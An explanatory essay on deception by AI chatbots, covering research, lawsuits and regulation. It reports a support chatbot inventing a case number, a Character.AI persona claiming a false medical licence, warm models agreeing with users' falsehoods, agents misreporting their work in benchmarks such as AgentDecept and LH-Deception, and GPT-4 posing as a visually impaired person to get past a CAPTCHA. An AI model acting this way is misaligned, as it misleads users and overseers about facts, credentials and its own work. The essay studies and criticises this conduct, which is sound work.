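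On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often. The increase was 8.6 points on the medical questions. When the user added a false belief to the question, for instance by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London, the gap between warm and original versions was 11 points. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. (The paper's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above most of these averages.)

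Retraining a model on almost anything can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. The cold versions did about as well as the original models or better. The warm versions apparently hadn't lost much general knowledge either, since they kept their scores on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test. A plausible explanation is that people who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other in the human writing models learn from, so a model that learns to be warm also learns to avoid contradicting people.

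The size of the effect in commercial chatbots is uncertain. The models tested date from 2024, and large companies use more complex training that may reward warmth and accuracy together. Instructing a model to be warm, as a company might in a system prompt, had a smaller and less consistent effect. Users may seldom ask a factual question, state a mistaken belief and say they are sad in the same message, although someone asking a companion chatbot about a frightening symptom could easily do so.

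Not all of these extra mistakes are deception. If a friendly model gets more trivia questions wrong when the user has expressed no opinion, the mistakes seem to be a side effect, since they do nothing to please the user. But when it agrees with a sad user that the Earth is flat, the false statement is part of how it pleases him.

### Reports of work that never happened

Chatbots increasingly carry out tasks and then report what they did. If whoever scores a model during training sees only its final message, a convincing false claim of success may score as well as real success. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera exploited the same weakness. Leaving out bad news can also earn a good score. If a report doesn't mention that a file was missing, the reader may rely on figures that the model could never have looked up.

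Customers can rarely check such reports. Daniel Fisk Bennett, a counsellor and video creator in Washington State, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to his legal name so he could get paid. According to the television station KIRO 7, Facebook's support chatbot took him in circles for days. When he asked whether it was really escalating his case or only saying so, it insisted that it was, gave him a case number and said a human agent should reply soon.

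Fisk Bennett grew suspicious and asked the chatbot whether it had intentionally misled him by claiming, just to satisfy his request, that it had created a ticket. It replied, "Yeah, kinda. I generated a fake Case ID to play along", and offered to try creating a real one.

This apparent confession is no evidence of motive, because the question already contained the full accusation, including the motive, and the chatbot only had to agree. A chatbot is likely to agree in such an exchange, especially if it leans towards pleasing people. If he had asked whether a software fault had deleted his ticket, it might just as readily have apologised for the fault.

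A chatbot also doesn't normally have a record of its reasons. It writes an explanation by continuing the conversation, which includes the message with the case number but not the reason the model produced it. Park and colleagues list "unfaithful reasoning", in which a model's stated reasons don't match how it reached its answer, as a form of AI deception. On that view, the confession might itself be deceptive.

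The reply isn't good evidence that the ticket was fake, since the chatbot could have made up the reply too. Meta's records would show whether the chatbot sent a command to the support system, but the company didn't respond to KIRO 7's three requests for comment. The name problem lasted about a month, and somebody fixed it while the station was interviewing Fisk Bennett. That could have happened whether the ticket never existed or was real and sat in a slow queue.

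Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that if a made-up ticket number satisfies people, it is "a fully valid solution" by the measure the system is optimising. Such behaviour could therefore arise without anyone at Meta wanting it. To show that this happened, someone would need to know how Meta trained the chatbot and how often it invents case numbers. It would be deception if the numbers are fake and the chatbot gives them out regularly because customers then go away, but the published evidence is also consistent with a single bad conversation.

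Researchers can compare a model's claims with a log of its actions instead of asking the model about its motives. *AgentDecept* (2026) does this with AI agents that use software tools across several steps. It judges each claim when the agent makes it and records whether the agent later corrects it. Each task that puts the agent under pressure is paired with a version that has the same goal but no pressure. If an agent misreports its work only in the pressured version, the task's difficulty is unlikely to be the cause. An investigator with access to Meta's logs could similarly compare chats in which customers demanded an escalation with chats in which they didn't.

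### A psychiatrist called Emilie

A persona may be enough to make a chatbot claim false qualifications, even without any reward for satisfying a customer. In 2026 an investigator for the state of Pennsylvania opened a free account on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to, and searched for "psychiatry". He picked a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

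The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which opened the state's lawsuit against the company on 1 May, describes what followed. The investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years, and to hold a British registration. When he then asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave him an invalid licence number.

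The model probably produced all this the way the chatbot in Diep's experiment invented a neurosurgeon's training. A psychiatrist in a story would have a medical school and a licence, so the model supplied them. According to the law firm Dechert, a user had created Emilie. The user supplied a job title, but nothing in the petition suggests that they wrote the licence number, and the company's model apparently added the other details.

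Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit but told Engadget that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*). It also warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. According to Dechert, the company argues that someone who has been told a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

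That is a fair point for much of the conversation. Someone who picks a character described as a psychiatrist, with themselves as the patient, may well want to act out a scene, and asking Emilie about medical school could be part of it. The investigator also knew he was talking to a chatbot, so he wasn't deceived. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April, but the petition doesn't say how many people that involved or whether any of them thought they were consulting a doctor. The state doesn't need to show that anyone did, because Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured.

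The question about the licence is different, because a person who describes his own symptoms and then asks whether his doctor may practise in his home state could be checking whether to trust the advice. A chatbot can't detect which users are acting, and Emilie's answer would have been the same for all of them. A licence number is also an odd detail to add to a story, since its only ordinary use is to let people verify a claim. It would have given patients who didn't check it more reason to believe Emilie, and even those who checked might not always have found the mistake. The local station WNEP reported that the chatbot gave the station's journalists a real doctor's licence number, according to a headline in a list of news coverage from Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro's office.

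The working definition requires a pattern, and there is some evidence of one. The administration says its investigation found several Character.AI characters claiming to be licensed medical professionals. The claims served to keep up a persona on a service that earns money when people enjoy its personas. By this standard, anyone who believed the claims was deceived, even if the character's creator only wanted role-play. It is not known how many people believed them.

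*AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026) described the case as ongoing in August. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October, and its chief executive partly blamed legal and regulatory difficulties, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

### Deception in the laboratory

Many laboratory tests of deception give the model a reason to deceive, by instructing it to, pressuring it or placing it in a scenario where lying is to its advantage. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests whether models also deceive when the request is harmless. In its puzzles, the model reads a list of who can contact whom and has to say whether one person can reach another through the chain. In some puzzles a link is missing, so the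 right answer is no.

After a long puzzle, the researchers ask a short question about the missing link. A model that said the message can get through may then correctly state that the link doesn't exist. The paper treats this conflict as a sign that the model's first answer went against what it "believed". It also measures whether a model's mistakes lean in one direction, such as towards inventing links, which it treats as a sign of a hidden goal. The paper reports widespread deception by these measures across 16 leading models. Both measures generally rose as the puzzles got harder, and larger models weren't always better.

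An ordinary lapse could produce the same conflict. A tired student can get a long proof wrong and still correctly answer a simple question about one of its steps, without having lied. A lean towards "yes" is harder to explain as random error, but it could be a shortcut, since most long chains that people write about do connect. The paper doesn't identify what a model would gain by claiming that two strangers in a puzzle can reach each other. Its results are good evidence that models make lopsided and inconsistent mistakes on harmless questions, but much weaker evidence that these mistakes serve a purpose.

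*OpenDeception* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), later accepted at ICML, another machine-learning conference, has the opposite weakness, because its scenarios leave little doubt about the goal. The 50 scenarios cover things like selling products, fraud and extracting private information. One language model plays an AI with an aim, and a second plays the user. The first model writes its thoughts before each message, and the researchers read these for signs that it plans to mislead. In the version released in 2025, the 11 models tested showed such plans in more than 80% of cases and deceived the simulated user in more than half.

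A good reason to use a simulated user is that it spares real people from attempted fraud. But the 80% figure describes how models behave in scenarios designed to elicit deception, and it shows little about how they behave in an ordinary conversation on a shopping site. The success rate is even harder to interpret, because a language model playing a customer may be easier to fool than a person, since it tends to go along with what it is told, or harder to fool, since its training data includes so much about scams.

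## Is the danger small or far in the future?

Laboratory tests show that models can deceive, and cases like Big sis Billie show that people sometimes believe them. Neither measures how much harm chatbots do overall. Chatbots have more than a billion users, so they could be fairly safe and still be involved in a few terrible cases, and European regulators treat most chatbots as a minor risk. Other writers take machine deception seriously but expect the most serious harm to come later, from more capable systems.

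### The case for calling most chatbots low-risk

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI. It bans some practices, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring and marking exams, and imposes almost none on spam filters. Most chatbots fall in between, in the class usually called "limited risk". The main duty there, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. According to the European Commission, high-risk systems will need much more, including risk assessments, activity logs and human oversight, from December 2027 (August 2028 for those built into products such as lifts).

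The classes rest on a definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A shop's chatbot that gives the wrong delivery date causes annoyance, while a faulty credit score can leave somebody without a home. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, uses this definition in *Risk levels*, which groups customer service chatbots with spam filters and computer games as applications without particular risks. The regulator adds that most systems in the limited-risk class "pose only a low risk", although it mentions manipulation as a reason for transparency.

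In early 2023, EU legislators considered classifying chatbots as high-risk. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that the danger depends on how people use the text. Invented material is fine in a novel but not in a scientific journal. A blanket label would also have covered the writing aid Grammarly and the programming tool GitHub Copilot, and compliance costs could have limited tools that many people use for free. The Center wanted lawmakers to deal with misinformation through laws for particular sectors, such as the Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms and search engines.

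A defender of this view could now add that most people who open ChatGPT know what it is, and that the month-long trials of companionship found no large lasting harm on average. They could also point out that chatbots can explain a legal letter or a diagnosis at whatever level the reader needs. Fraud is already illegal with or without a chatbot, and Pennsylvania could sue over Emilie under its ordinary medical licensing law.

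Existing law probably gives less protection than this argument requires, though. People can't complain about a deception until they notice it, and fraud usually requires proof of intent. Rules for platforms may not cover what a chatbot tells one person in private. The Commission itself says existing legislation gives some protection but not enough.

The Center's point about use counts against labeling a whole chatbot "low-risk" as much as "high-risk", because the same chatbot may help with a novel and later answer a question about chest pain. BEUC (2021), a European consumer group, had already complained that the strictest rules would not cover virtual assistants, and asked for basic duties of fairness and transparency for every AI system.

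The legal class isn't a finding that deception by chatbots does little harm. The European Commission proposed the classes in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its officials acknowledged then that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give deception, fraud and manipulation at scale as reasons for the disclosure duty. They also warn that a system that meets this duty can still be classed as high-risk or be illegal. The Act has banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI since February 2025.

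### Deception as a problem for later

In October 2018, the roboticist Ronald Arkin warned in *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, published in Technology and Society, that "the time of robotic deception is rapidly approaching". He feared that people might one day be unable to trust their own devices. Google had played its recording of Duplex booking a salon appointment five months earlier, and ELIZA was already more than fifty years old.

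Surveys of catastrophic risk can leave a similar impression. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses deception mainly under "rogue AIs", where the worry is that a system might seem to be under human control when it isn't. Someone who read about deception only there could easily conclude that it begins when machines start to plan against us. The survey does cover present systems too, and it would be unfair to expect a work about catastrophes to dwell on invented complaint numbers. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's best-known warning is also about the future. According to The Conversation, he told CNN in 2023 that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation.

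Some evidence links deception to capability. Park and colleagues describe a test in which a model knows which of two rooms holds an expensive item and a burglar asks it where to look. GPT-4 sent the burglar to the wrong room 98% of the time, and less advanced models did worse. Many decent people would also lie to a burglar, so the test is better evidence that GPT-4 could deceive than that it would mislead a customer. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) goes further and argues that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when circumstances trigger it.

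Deception that takes planning may be a small or distant danger, but the kinds that people meet every day often need very little capability. ELIZA rearranged the user's own words, and a company can give any chatbot a human name. Newer models also don't always mislead more than older ones. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.1 admitted to being an AI far more often than the older GPT-4o.

Peter, West and Riemer (2025), in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, argue that the machine people expect in the future already exists, since chatbots match or exceed most people at communicating. They cite research by Anthropic in which its Claude 3 model was most persuasive when it was allowed to make things up. Their main fear, a fairly mundane one, is that a trusted companion chatbot will slip product recommendations into a conversation.

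Park and colleagues call malicious uses such as fraud the most immediate risk and loss of control over AI a long-term one, and they treat slower damage to people's beliefs as a separate concern. The same behaviour can matter for more than one of these risks. In a test that The Conversation describes, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle for it by pretending to be a person with impaired vision. The worker lost very little, but GPT-4 had used deception to get past a barrier meant to stop machines, which also concerns people who worry about loss of control.

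### Do present and future harms compete for attention?

Some critics think talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is harming now. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the debate about existential risk speculative and wants governments to act on job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) raises the opposite concern, that critics use immediate risks to push much larger ones aside, and asks why people can't care about both.

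The regulators' definition of risk partly supports that reply. If risk is probability times severity, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths counts for as much as a million certain deaths. But nobody can estimate the probability of a billion deaths well, whereas we can at least read the transcript of a conversation with Big sis Billie.

There is little evidence that worrying about one AI danger makes the public worry less about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate problems largely unsupported, since attention to those problems has held steady or grown. Research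 money and officials' time may be scarcer than concern, and the experiment didn't measure either. It also didn't test whether focusing on today's chatbots makes people neglect later dangers.

The two sets of concerns also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other catastrophes more likely or worse. For example, if people stop believing voices on the phone, a health agency may struggle to reach them in a pandemic. Some remedies address both. An auditor who compares a chatbot's reports with a log of its actions can catch an invented complaint number today, and the same check would be useful with a more capable system that was concealing something more serious.

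### Per conversation, per person and in total

"Low risk" can mean that a typical conversation is safe, that a typical user is safe, or that the total harm is small. One of these can be true without the others, and much of the disagreement about chatbots seems to come from people using different meanings.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has the largest relevant dataset, 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI models to look for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality. Severe cases, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, made up 0.076% of the total, or about one conversation in 1,300. The chatbot most often distorted reality through flattering agreement, such as answering "CONFIRMED" to someone who believed that relatives and intelligence services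 were stalking them.

A risk of one in 1,300 per conversation is low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. The rate could well be higher for another company's chatbot, since about 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, where problems were rare.

The risk per person depends on how the cases are spread. If someone had one conversation a day and every conversation carried the same 0.076% risk, their chance of at least one severe case in a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.00076)^365, or about 24%. In reality the risk isn't spread evenly. When Sharma and colleagues also counted moderate cases and cases in which users handed over their moral judgments or personal decisions, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% for those about software.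 Someone going through a divorce could therefore have problems repeatedly, while a programmer might use Claude for years without any.

All these figures describe conversations that *could* mislead someone. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory, in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,000. They think this is probably an underestimate, because people who never discover the mistake don't come back to report it. That's plausible, but errors by the AI rater could make the figure too high or too low. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

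### Multiplying out OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress, but doesn't give the number of people. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, and The Decoder multiplied the percentages by that figure to estimate how many people they represent.

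| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026. The same percentages of that number would be 840,000 people in the first row and 1.8 million in each of the others, but the percentages may have changed.

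The problem looks smaller when measured by messages than by users. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in one message in 10,000, but in about one user in 1,400, because people send many messages a week and a single worrying one is enough for a user to be counted. ChatGPT was receiving 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, so one in 10,000 would be roughly 1.8 million messages a week.

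The weekly figure alone doesn't give a yearly total, because some people may show these signs in more than one week. If the same 560,000 people showed them every week, the yearly total would also be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million.

The 560,000 figure counts people whose messages to ChatGPT in a given week suggest they may be ill, not people ChatGPT has harmed. Some were ill before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have had a reply that sent them to a doctor. OpenAI also warns that its categories overlap, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

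Many of those people may not be ill, because detecting rare conditions produces a lot of false alarms. If one user in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, a detector that catches every such case but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag one user correctly and about ten by mistake among 10,000 users. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

To estimate how many of the 560,000 were harmed by deception, we would need to know how many are really ill, how often ChatGPT told them something false, how often they believed it, and how often believing it harmed them. OpenAI said an update cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but not how common such replies were before. If ChatGPT misled one in ten of the people flagged, and one in ten of those were harmed as a result, the total would be 5,600 people a week. If both rates were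 one in two, it would be 140,000. Nobody has published the data needed to tell which figure is closer.

The 560,000 isn't an upper limit either, because people who are deceived may show no sign of psychosis. Examples include a customer who wrongly thinks her complaint is on file and someone who has just sent money to a romance scammer. Emotional attachment is more closely related to deception about a chatbot's inner states, but someone can be attached to ChatGPT while knowing that it feels nothing.

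### Why the harm is hard to measure

People who believe a falsehood don't complain about it, and may even be pleased. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. A company that looked for deception in its customer feedback could therefore miss it. Surveys also miss deception that people don't notice. For example, British adults told the UK institute when they had been *unsure* about a machine, which leaves out the times they never suspected one.

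Some effects would also build up too slowly for a four-week trial to detect. Park and colleagues worry that people are less likely to check a claim that flatters them, and that common errors could become entrenched as people rely on chatbots instead of an encyclopedia. Testing this would mean following people for years and comparing them with people who don't use chatbots, who get harder to find every year.

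Lawsuits and medical case reports describe what happened to particular people in much more detail, but they are a selected sample. Families sue when something terrible has happened and a chat log survives. Someone who saw a doctor because a chatbot persuaded them to has no reason to sue, and someone who lost £40 because of a false answer probably won't bother.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reviews 35 studies and lists delusions, dependency and suicidality among the reported harms, especially for vulnerable people. Not all of these studies are evidence of harm, since they include a 2005 experiment on relationships with computers and a 2018 study in which a chatbot reduced users' distress. *The Parallel Consultation* is more cautious about "AI-associated psychosis", which isn't an established diagnosis. It argues that reports of people becoming psychotic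 while using chatbots can suggest how harm might happen but can't establish the cause.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient with drug-induced psychosis. The doctors saw the chatbot as one of several things that then made the psychosis worse, but not as the main cause. It would be misleading either to count this patient as a victim of a chatbot or to leave the chatbot out.

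As with loneliness, a link between heavy chatbot use and paranoia wouldn't show which came first, because people in trouble seek out chatbots. About one in 300 of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed that radio and television were sending them messages. But unlike a television, a chatbot can answer a frightened person's questions or agree that the neighbours are spying on him.

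The companies have much better data than anyone else on how people use their chatbots. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users spend over three hours at a stretch on ChatGPT. This is reassuring about the typical teenager, but the figure measures time rather than false beliefs or harm, and 2% of a very large group can still be a lot of children. The same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media, which had tested little more than a dozen accounts, reported that ChatGPT's warnings to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or never. OpenAI replied that many of the tests might have ended before the parental controls were fully active, and Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough for the controls to work. Only OpenAI can say how often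 the warnings fail for real families, although outsiders can test whether they fail.

### Demonstrated, plausible and unmeasured harms

Randomised experiments have demonstrated some fairly small harms, such as people being less willing to apologise after receiving flattering advice. There is also strong evidence of severe harm in individual cases, above all the transcript that shows why Thongbue Wongbandue set off for New York. Interviews with former scam workers establish that criminals use language models to deceive people, but not how much more money they steal as a result.

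Chatbots plausibly make some people's delusions worse. Their tendency to agree is a believable mechanism, and there are enough case reports to take the possibility seriously, but there is no good comparison with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. The evidence on lasting emotional dependence is similarly limited. Four weeks with a warmer chatbot made people sadder to say goodbye, but it is unknown whether this damages their lives over several years.

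Other harms have not been measured. Nobody knows how many people have acted on a false confirmation from a customer-service chatbot, how much this harmed them, or whether years of agreeable answers make people worse at noticing their own mistakes. The low-risk view is therefore well supported for a typical conversation but much less so for the total harm, which could be modest or very large. The view that deception is a future problem is correct only for the kinds that depend on planning or on escaping human control.

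## Does treating machine deception as taboo or impossible allow harm?

Nobody has measured many of the harms that chatbots may cause, and one possible reason is that people hesitate to call the cause deception. The word sounds like an accusation, so designers avoid using it about their own work. Other people define deception as intentional, which means that a chatbot can't deceive anyone. Several researchers think that these habits let harm continue. Put together from their writings, the argument has four steps:

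1. People keep the word "deception" for malice and malfunction, or say that a machine without intentions cannot deceive.
2. Illusions that belong to a product's normal design therefore have no name.
3. Nobody measures or regulates what has no name, or holds anyone responsible for it.
4. Harm from these illusions therefore continues.

Umbrello and Natale (2024) support the first step in *Reframing Deception for Human-Centered AI*, where they argue that because "deception" has such negative connotations, researchers have mostly applied the word to exceptional cases, in which a technology fails or somebody uses it maliciously. Sharkey and Sharkey describe and reject the other obstacle, the view that deception requires intent.

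The idea that everyday illusions go unnamed and unquestioned comes from Simone Natale's work on banal deception. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) adds that such illusions can go unnoticed by users and fall outside current design and legal standards. Sharkey and Sharkey make the clearest link to harm, calling recognising deception a first step towards preventing its harmful effects.

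### Natale's idea of banal deception

Natale first used "banal deception" for AI that doesn't pass for human but still has a name, voice or manner that makes people respond to it socially. He later extended the term to other media in *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (2024). His examples there include:

- Film shows a series of still images, which viewers see as movement.
- The MP3 format leaves out sounds that people can't hear, so a compressed song still seems complete.
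- A Zoom call gives people a sense that someone far away is present.
- Counts of likes on social media give people a pleasant feeling of contact, which also keeps them on the platform.
- Followers feel close to an influencer who may employ a manager and study audience figures.
- Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, has a human-sounding female voice, and the companion chatbot Replika has a personality.
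- ChatGPT displays its replies word by word, as if someone were spelling them out.

The last example is weaker than it looks because a language model does produce its reply piece by piece. Still, a company could wait and show the whole reply at once.

In all these cases, film-makers and engineers studied how people see, hear and deal with one another, and designed their products to suit. Natale therefore considers deception part of how media work rather than a fault in them. Phishing is an abuse of email, which works without it, but cinema depends on the illusion of movement.

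Natale identifies five characteristics of banal deception. It is ordinary, it has some value for the user, and people don't think of it as deception. It also leaves them room to fill in details, so each owner of a voice assistant may imagine a slightly different personality behind the voice. Finally, designers work to produce it, which is why he prefers "deception" to "illusion".

People say goodnight to Alexa while knowing that it won't sleep, and Natale thinks they accept the illusion partly because it makes the device easier to live with. He argues that people can believe and disbelieve something at the same time, as followers do when they know that an influencer's life is staged but still feel that they know the person.

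Natale also doesn't think banal deception is necessarily harmless. The friendly voice that makes Alexa pleasant to use could also help sell products or political opinions, and giving an obedient assistant a female voice may reinforce a stereotype. He puts banal deception and fraud on one continuum because they exploit the same human tendencies. For instance, film's realism helps audiences enjoy a story, but it has also made film a powerful tool for propaganda.

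### One diagnosis, several conclusions

Adar, Tan and Teevan made a similar complaint about research on how people use computers in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013), a decade before Umbrello and Natale. They argued that the stigma attached to deception, though often justified, had led researchers to concentrate on eliminating malicious deception and ignore "benevolent deception", which benefits the user as well as the developer.

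Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes cases from Eytan Adar's collection. When the electronic telephone exchanges of the 1960s made a switching error, they put the call through to a wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again. More recently, researchers have experimented with rehabilitation robots that under-report how hard a patient is pushing, so that the patient pushes harder.

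The robot is a plausible example of benevolent deception, but the telephone exchange is a less convincing one. It spared callers an error message, but it also protected the phone company's reputation for reliability by letting customers blame themselves. In Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, Adar says that transparency is generally the best option, and that a company would be on questionable ground if it deceived people for their own good without permission.

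Adar and his co-authors wanted designers to think about useful deception instead of avoiding the subject. Umbrello and Natale similarly want designers of conversational AI to develop banal deception "for social good" while avoiding its risks. Sharkey and Sharkey want people to recognise deception mainly so that they can prevent harm, especially to children and to older people with dementia. They accept some illusions and agree that a robot seal can improve a patient's well-being, but they worry that relatives may visit less often because the robot seems like enough company.

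Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, take a position between these. They accuse designers of a "sin of omission" for treating human-like features as a pleasant extra without considering their effects. Their framework grades machines from those that make no human-like claims to those that claim emotions and a lasting self. They would allow the top level only in rare emergencies, such as talking someone out of suicide. They also want users to consent beforehand, which a stranger in a suicidal crisis probably could not have done.

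### Training models to deceive

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, apply similar reasoning to research that makes models deceptive on purpose. They cite experiments in which models deceived without being designed to, and others in which standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour. They argue that restricting research would leave researchers less able to detect and correct such behaviour, and would not make it disappear.

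The proposed safeguards have four levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The level would depend on what a deceptive method could do if someone misused it, regardless of the researchers' purpose. Researchers doing riskier work would have to develop ways to detect the deception at the same time. The riskiest work would also require outside security audits and limits on publication.

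The comparison with microbes doesn't fully justify training new deceptive models, because a laboratory that studies a virus usually starts with one that already infects people, and researchers can likewise study models that already deceive. Starace and colleagues answer that watching a model deceive doesn't reveal how the deception works or what would disrupt it. That is a reasonable case for some experiments. It is less clear that a taboo is preventing them, since the EU's AI Act explicitly exempts research from its ban on harmful deceptive systems. A more pressing problem may be that publishing a method helps people who want to deceive, which is why the proposed safeguards limit publication.

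### How strong is the taboo?

The stigma that Adar and colleagues describe did not stop researchers from studying harmful deception. According to Pacific Standard, researchers had studied malicious tricks in software extensively, mostly to detect and police them, but had neglected helpful deception. The argument that the taboo allows harm depends on a third category, ordinary design that does harm, and Adar's complaint gives that argument little direct support.

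Robotics researchers have discussed deception fairly openly instead of treating it as taboo. British research funders warned against deceptive robot design in 2010. *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (2013) reported that there was very little research on the subject and that nobody had yet proposed basic definitions or metrics, but its title openly refers to deception's benefits. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, describes experts who are trying to adapt human deceptive techniques for robots in care and service work. *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics* divides the literature between those who think deception is essential to a robot's usefulness and those who think it is unethical.

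Software designers also have a name, "dark patterns," for a large family of tricks that lead people into choices they didn't intend, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and ten to cancel. Narwane and colleagues cite an ontology of these patterns and a 2019 study that searched about 11,000 shopping websites for them.

They object that this research has focused on visible tricks in an interface, whereas a chatbot can influence people through the wording of ordinary conversation. That is a fair description of the older work, but newer studies have begun to address the omission. Babel and colleagues call human-like design itself a dark pattern when a machine claims qualities it lacks. De Freitas and colleagues have counted how often companion apps make users feel guilty for leaving.

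Governments have taken up the subject too. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested whether chatbots admit to being machines, and European officials gave deception as one reason for requiring disclosure. Software designers probably did treat machine deception as taboo, but the taboo seems to have been weak in robotics and to be fading elsewhere.

The view that deception requires intent is more durable than one based on embarrassment, because it is a philosophical position. But it need not leave people unprotected, since someone who holds it can call a chatbot's false statement misleading rather than deceptive and still want to forbid it. Pennsylvania's lawsuit over the chatbot psychiatrist, for example, relied on a medical licensing law.

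### Does an illusion without a name go unmeasured?

Researchers measured some everyday illusions under less accusing names long before anyone called them banal deception. Clifford Nass and his colleagues showed in the 1990s that people are polite to computers, and later researchers have run many experiments on "anthropomorphism", the tendency to see human traits in things.

Still, the choice of name can affect what researchers ask. An experiment on anthropomorphism may measure how human a chatbot seems and how much people like it. Calling the same design deceptive raises the questions of whether users believe something false and who gains from it. This version of the taboo argument is more modest and more convincing. Babel and colleagues cite some support for it, a study of technology workers which found that confused ideas about what makes a machine "human-like" create hazards even when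 nobody means harm.

Researchers now also measure deception and call it that. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* calls it an "empirically demonstrated risk". *LH-Deception* (2025) put 11 leading models through long series of tasks under a simulated supervisor, with an independent auditor checking for deception. Models deceived more under pressure from events, and more deception tended to go with lower trust from the supervisor. But these deceptions are mostly false reports about work, which people would always have recognised as deceptive. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots is closer to Natale's subject, because it measured whether people came to believe that AI has feelings.

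Agreement on terms is still poor. Starace and colleagues report that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. But those papers describe programs built to deceive, so their writers presumably weren't avoiding the word. Starace and colleagues attribute the lack of common definitions and measures partly to separate groups of researchers having little contact.

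European regulation fits the taboo argument better. The main duty for chatbots in the EU's limited-risk class is to make clear that they are machines. This addresses deception about identity, the most familiar kind, but no equally specific duty covers a chatbot's claim to have missed someone. A simpler explanation for this gap is that an inspector can easily check whether a chatbot identified itself, while a rule about professed feelings would require some agreement on what users believe and what the machine might feel.

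The experiment by Rosero and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that people fail to hold anyone responsible for machine deception because they lack a word for it. Many readers called the robot's complaint of soreness deceptive without naming any person behind it, whereas most named somebody behind the secret filming. That is perhaps because secret filming suggests that someone wants the footage, while it isn't obvious who would want a robot to complain of soreness.

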